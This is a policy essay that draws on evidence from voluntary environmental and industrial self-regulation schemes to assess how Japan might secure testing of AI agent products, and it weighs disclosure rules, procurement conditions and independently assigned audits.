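Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for firms' choice to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so this put members three to four years behind.

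The same two researchers found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year by one method and 0.66 by another. The estimates differ so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. AI products have both kinds of failure. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the customer notices and may cancel the contract. If a chatbot ranks job applicants unfairly, the people it harms aren't the vendor's customers and may never find out. Voluntary testing is therefore more likely to prevent the invoice error than the unfair ranking.

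ISO 14001 has the better record. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each spent in breach of clean air rules. After adjusting for which facilities chose to join, they estimated that certification reduced this time by about 25 days a year. Without the adjustment, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and others 12.5%, a difference of only four days a year, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, also finds that certified facilities pollute less on average.

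This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI management, but the improvement in the 2005 study was in compliance with binding law. Potoski and Prakash say explicitly that they are not claiming voluntary programmes can replace such law, or that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. Generally, no law on product testing applies to a Japanese vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

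### Do the firms that hold back drag others down?

Suppose an invoice agent costs $50,000 a year to test properly. A vendor with 100 customers who each pay $10,000 would spend 5% of its revenue on testing, and a rival that skipped the tests could undercut its prices by that much. For a vendor with 10,000 such customers, the tests would cost only 0.05% of revenue. Skipping tests therefore gives a firm a significant advantage mainly among small vendors.

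Firms may also be tempted to leave self-regulation to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) points out that a whole industry suffers if it fails to regulate itself. Each firm can therefore hope that the others will protect its reputation. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the codes that trade associations impose on their members, notes that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. A study of Responsible Care for the Australian Institute of Criminology suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the code on the few that would otherwise free-ride.

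The American evidence gives some reason for optimism. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving Responsible Care to avoid association with dirty ones, or that dirty companies were rushing to join. Non-members' emissions also fell faster after the programme began. The main problem was that members did too little, rather than the conduct of non-members.

Keidanren's climate plan, which ran from 1997 to 2012, is the closest precedent for Japan's AI guidelines. Industries set their own targets, government committees reviewed their progress, and nobody was punished for missing a target. Keidanren's *Trajectory of Japanese Business Communities' Efforts to Counter Global Warming* (2016) presents the plan as a great success. The 34 industrial and energy sectors aimed to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and from 2008 to 2012 their emissions averaged 12.1% below it, including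 emission credits. Without the credits, the figures in Keidanren's chart imply a fall of about 9.5%, though a note beside the chart gives 0.5%, probably a misprint. Of the 61 participating industries and companies, 29 raised their targets, including the telecoms company KDDI, which has also reported on its AI practices to the OECD.

To find where the reductions came from, Lu and colleagues separated the effects of economic growth, changes in the mix of industries, and changes in emissions per unit of output. Between 1990 and 2011, changes in the mix of industries cut manufacturing emissions by more than 250 million tonnes, while changes in emissions per unit of output added about 50 million. Only about 40% of the participating sectors reduced their emissions per unit of output, the main thing a climate plan for factories should improve.

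The plan seemed to work better in sectors dominated by a few large firms, perhaps because each firm was more visible. This pattern is weak, since market concentration explained only about 12% of the differences between sectors. If it is real, it suggests the plan would work less well in enterprise AI, which has many small vendors. But those vendors depend on a few model suppliers, which could apply pressure that the vendors don't apply to one another.

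The plan also made it hard to spot a firm that was doing too little. A diagram from Keidanren (2021) shows companies giving their data to industry bodies, which passed on only the totals for publication. Industries could also choose what to measure, as the campaign group Kiko Network complained, so an industry could choose an efficiency target and still increase its total emissions. The report of J-AISI's task force has the same limit because it gives no scores for members' products.

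### What separated the schemes that worked

| Scheme | Outside checks | What could happen to a poor performer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Not required | Expulsion, though none had occurred by 2000 | No faster fall in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Compulsory certification | Expulsion | No clear additional benefit |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audits of certified facilities | Little from the scheme, but fines from the government | Less time in breach of the law |
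| Keidanren's climate plan | Committees reviewed industry totals | Nothing beyond embarrassment | Little sign of cleaner production |
| American nuclear industry's scheme | Inspections by an industry body | A report to the regulator, which could close the plant | Lower accident risk, according to the main study of it |

King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care lacked "informed outsiders" who could inspect and punish members. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's scheme, whose organisers twice passed their own findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear scheme had only a few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so it resembles the frontier labs more than the hundreds of firms that build on their models.

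King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made such checks compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test their effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

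The certifiers checked whether companies had suitable management systems, and a company can have one without polluting less. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) advertises third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. As with the industry's progress in the 1990s, these figures don't show what the audits contributed, because they include no comparison with companies outside the programme.

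It also matters who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, the law required highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. For 233 randomly chosen plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, rechecked 20% of their readings and later added a bonus for accuracy.

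False passes fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution by 28%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because they were all introduced together.

Client-paid auditing can't by itself explain failure, since ISO 14001 generally relies on it too. But government inspectors also visited the facilities in the ISO study, about twice on average in 1995 and 1996. The evidence suggests that an audit works best when the auditor measures results, doesn't depend on the firm for future work, and reports to someone who can act. In Japan, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit focuses on management, the vendor chooses the auditor, and no regulator expects a report on the product.

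AI vendors are in one respect easier to discipline than chemical companies, because a vendor that loses access to Claude may have nothing to sell, whereas a company expelled from Responsible Care could keep running its factories. The labs therefore have a stronger sanction than a trade association has, although their usage policies don't make access conditional on vendors testing their products. But vendors' safety is harder to measure, because there is no public record of agents' failures comparable to the American emissions data. King and Lenox warned that their study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

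### Can the practices keep up with AI?

Voluntary schemes have usually changed slowly. Responsible Care took about 16 years to make outside certification compulsory. Five years after ISO 14001 came out, only 4% of the facilities in the American study had adopted it.

AI guidance can lag behind AI development. J-AISI took 22 months to add risks from agents to its evaluation guide, while OpenAI took 17 months to get from its 2025 framework to a model that reached the framework's highest danger level. After J-AISI updates a guide, vendors still have to read it, write tests and fix the problems they find.

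Software has an advantage over factories because a cloud provider can add a new test to its service overnight and offer it to every customer. Many vendor failures also have established remedies, such as the separate test database that Replit's agent lacked.

Still, more capable agents get longer tasks and wider permissions, so a fault that once produced a wrong sentence may now cause a wrong payment. A vendor whose testing is as good as it was two years ago could therefore be less safe today. The premise is probably true for simple precautions and doubtful for tests of what new agents can do. Legislation also has trouble keeping up, as the EU's delayed duties for high-risk products show.

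### Is it voluntary, or early compliance?

Even if all Japan's large vendors tested their agents thoroughly, that wouldn't prove that norms can spread without binding rules. Many of these vendors also sell in Europe, where testing will become compulsory for high-risk products, and they may expect stricter laws in Japan, so they could be complying in advance. They could also be trying to show that a new law is unnecessary, in which case their efforts might fade once the threat of legislation has passed.

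Older schemes have the same problem. Keidanren adopted its climate plan six months before the Kyoto Protocol, and Lu and colleagues say it did so to avoid government regulation. King lists the threat of regulation among the things that make voluntary programmes work. By 2002, American law covered 75% of the activities in Responsible Care's original codes, up from 13% in 1988, so some members that seemed to be acting voluntarily were doing what the law required or soon would.

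Japan's emissions trading scheme is a recent example. More than 700 companies joined its voluntary phase, which began in 2023. On 1 April 2026 it became compulsory for companies that directly emit at least 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 300 to 400 of them, according to ICAP's *Japan transitions its GX-ETS to the mandatory phase*. RIETI's *Japanese Emissions Trading System Set to Launch* describes the new phase as backed by penalties. Japan's economy ministry, METI, linked the full launch to making participation and targets fairer and more effective. The companies that volunteered may have cared about the climate, wanted to practise before the rules became binding, or both, and the number that joined doesn't show which.

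For AI, a researcher could separate the two by comparing products that European law treats differently. A recruitment agent is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, while an invoice agent probably isn't. Suppose a survey of Japanese vendors of similar size found these increases in the share of products that someone had tested before release:

| Product | Sold in Europe | Sold only in Japan |
|---|---|---|
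| Recruitment agent | 30 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Invoice agent | 12 percentage points | 8 percentage points |

The rise is 20 points larger for recruitment agents sold in Europe than for those sold only in Japan, but only 4 points larger for invoice agents. European customers might demand more testing of all agents, which would account for the 4 points. The other 16 would be a reasonable estimate of the law's effect. The 8-point rise for invoice agents sold only in Japan would be the best measure of spread without binding rules. If the rise were about the same for both kinds of agent in both markets, early compliance with the law would be a poor explanation.

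The numbers are invented, and real ones would be harder to interpret. A vendor that builds a testing team for its recruitment agent may also use it on its invoice agent, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is. The EU's decision in May 2026 to delay its high-risk duties offers another way to check for that effect. If exporters postponed testing their recruitment agents after the announcement but kept testing their invoice agents, they were probably preparing for the law.

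### The case against binding rules

The failures of voluntary schemes don't show that a law would do better. A law that lists particular tests would go out of date as quickly as J-AISI's first guide did, and would be harder to revise. Responsible Care also suggests that voluntary codes can serve as a trial for later laws, since American law later covered most of what the industry was already doing.

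Legal duties can also take time away from testing. Managers of plants with ISO 14001 certificates told Potoski and Prakash that the paperwork was substantial, and two drug companies hired extra staff to handle it. A vendor with two engineers can't easily do that. Legal duties, like testing, burden small firms most, and a large firm might even welcome a law that drives out its small competitors.

Gujarat's audits are the strongest evidence that law can produce token adoption. They were compulsory, and the regulator had real power. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants for some time. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for audits that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Their reports met the legal requirement but misled the regulator.

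Potoski and Prakash found that facilities obeyed clean air rules more often in states that fined a smaller share of offenders. Lenient regulators may win more cooperation, or states may be lenient because their firms already behave well. The data can't show which explanation is right.

These objections are strong against a law that requires every vendor to run a fixed list of tests and file a report, but much weaker against one that requires evidence about the finished product and leaves the methods open. After the experiment, Gujarat kept its audit requirement and, in 2015, officially adopted the new way of choosing, paying and checking auditors.

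### Options between guidance and law

One option is to make disclosure compulsory but let vendors choose their methods. Even small customers would then get the figures a careful buyer would ask for, such as how many whole tasks failed. The American emissions register similarly requires factories to publish what they release without telling them how to reduce it. Without that register, nobody could have shown that Responsible Care's members were doing no better than other firms.

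A vendor could game such a rule by choosing easy tests, so customers would also need to see example tasks. Small firms would need some relief. The emissions register exempts facilities with fewer than ten full-time employees, but headcount is a poor measure of risk in AI, where five people can build an agent that controls a telecoms network. It would make more sense to base the exemption on what the agent is allowed to do.

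Purchasing conditions need even less new law. A government can refuse to buy agents that lack test results, much as Ford refused to rely on suppliers without environmental certificates. Vendors that want public contracts then have a reason to test, and they may use the same tests for their other customers. These conditions won't affect vendors that sell only to small businesses. They could also exclude small firms from public contracts, unless the government pays for some of the testing or accepts a short set of tests for low-risk products.

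Governments could also protect firms that report their own incidents and near misses. About 25 American states gave companies some legal protection for environmental violations that they found in their own audits and promptly disclosed and corrected. But Potoski and Prakash found that facilities in these states spent about 6 percentage points more of their time in breach of clean air rules. The protection didn't necessarily cause the breaches, because states with more violations may have been more likely to pass these laws. A safer rule would stop lawyers and regulators from using the report itself as evidence, but leave the firm liable for the harm.

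The last option is a voluntary code with serious audits, based on what worked in Gujarat. Vendors that joined would pay into a common pool, and an independent body would assign the auditors. The auditors would attack the finished product and count its failures, and a second team would repeat a random 20% of the audits. If an auditor falsified five reports, the second team would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of those audits (1 − 0.8⁵). For ten reports, the chance would be about 89%.

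Such a code would still need to give careless vendors a reason to join and to penalize those that fail. The labs could do both by making the audit a condition of access for the riskiest agents. In Japan, J-AISI could assign the auditors. Its staff is too small to audit every vendor, but it would need far fewer people to choose auditors at random and check a sample of their work.
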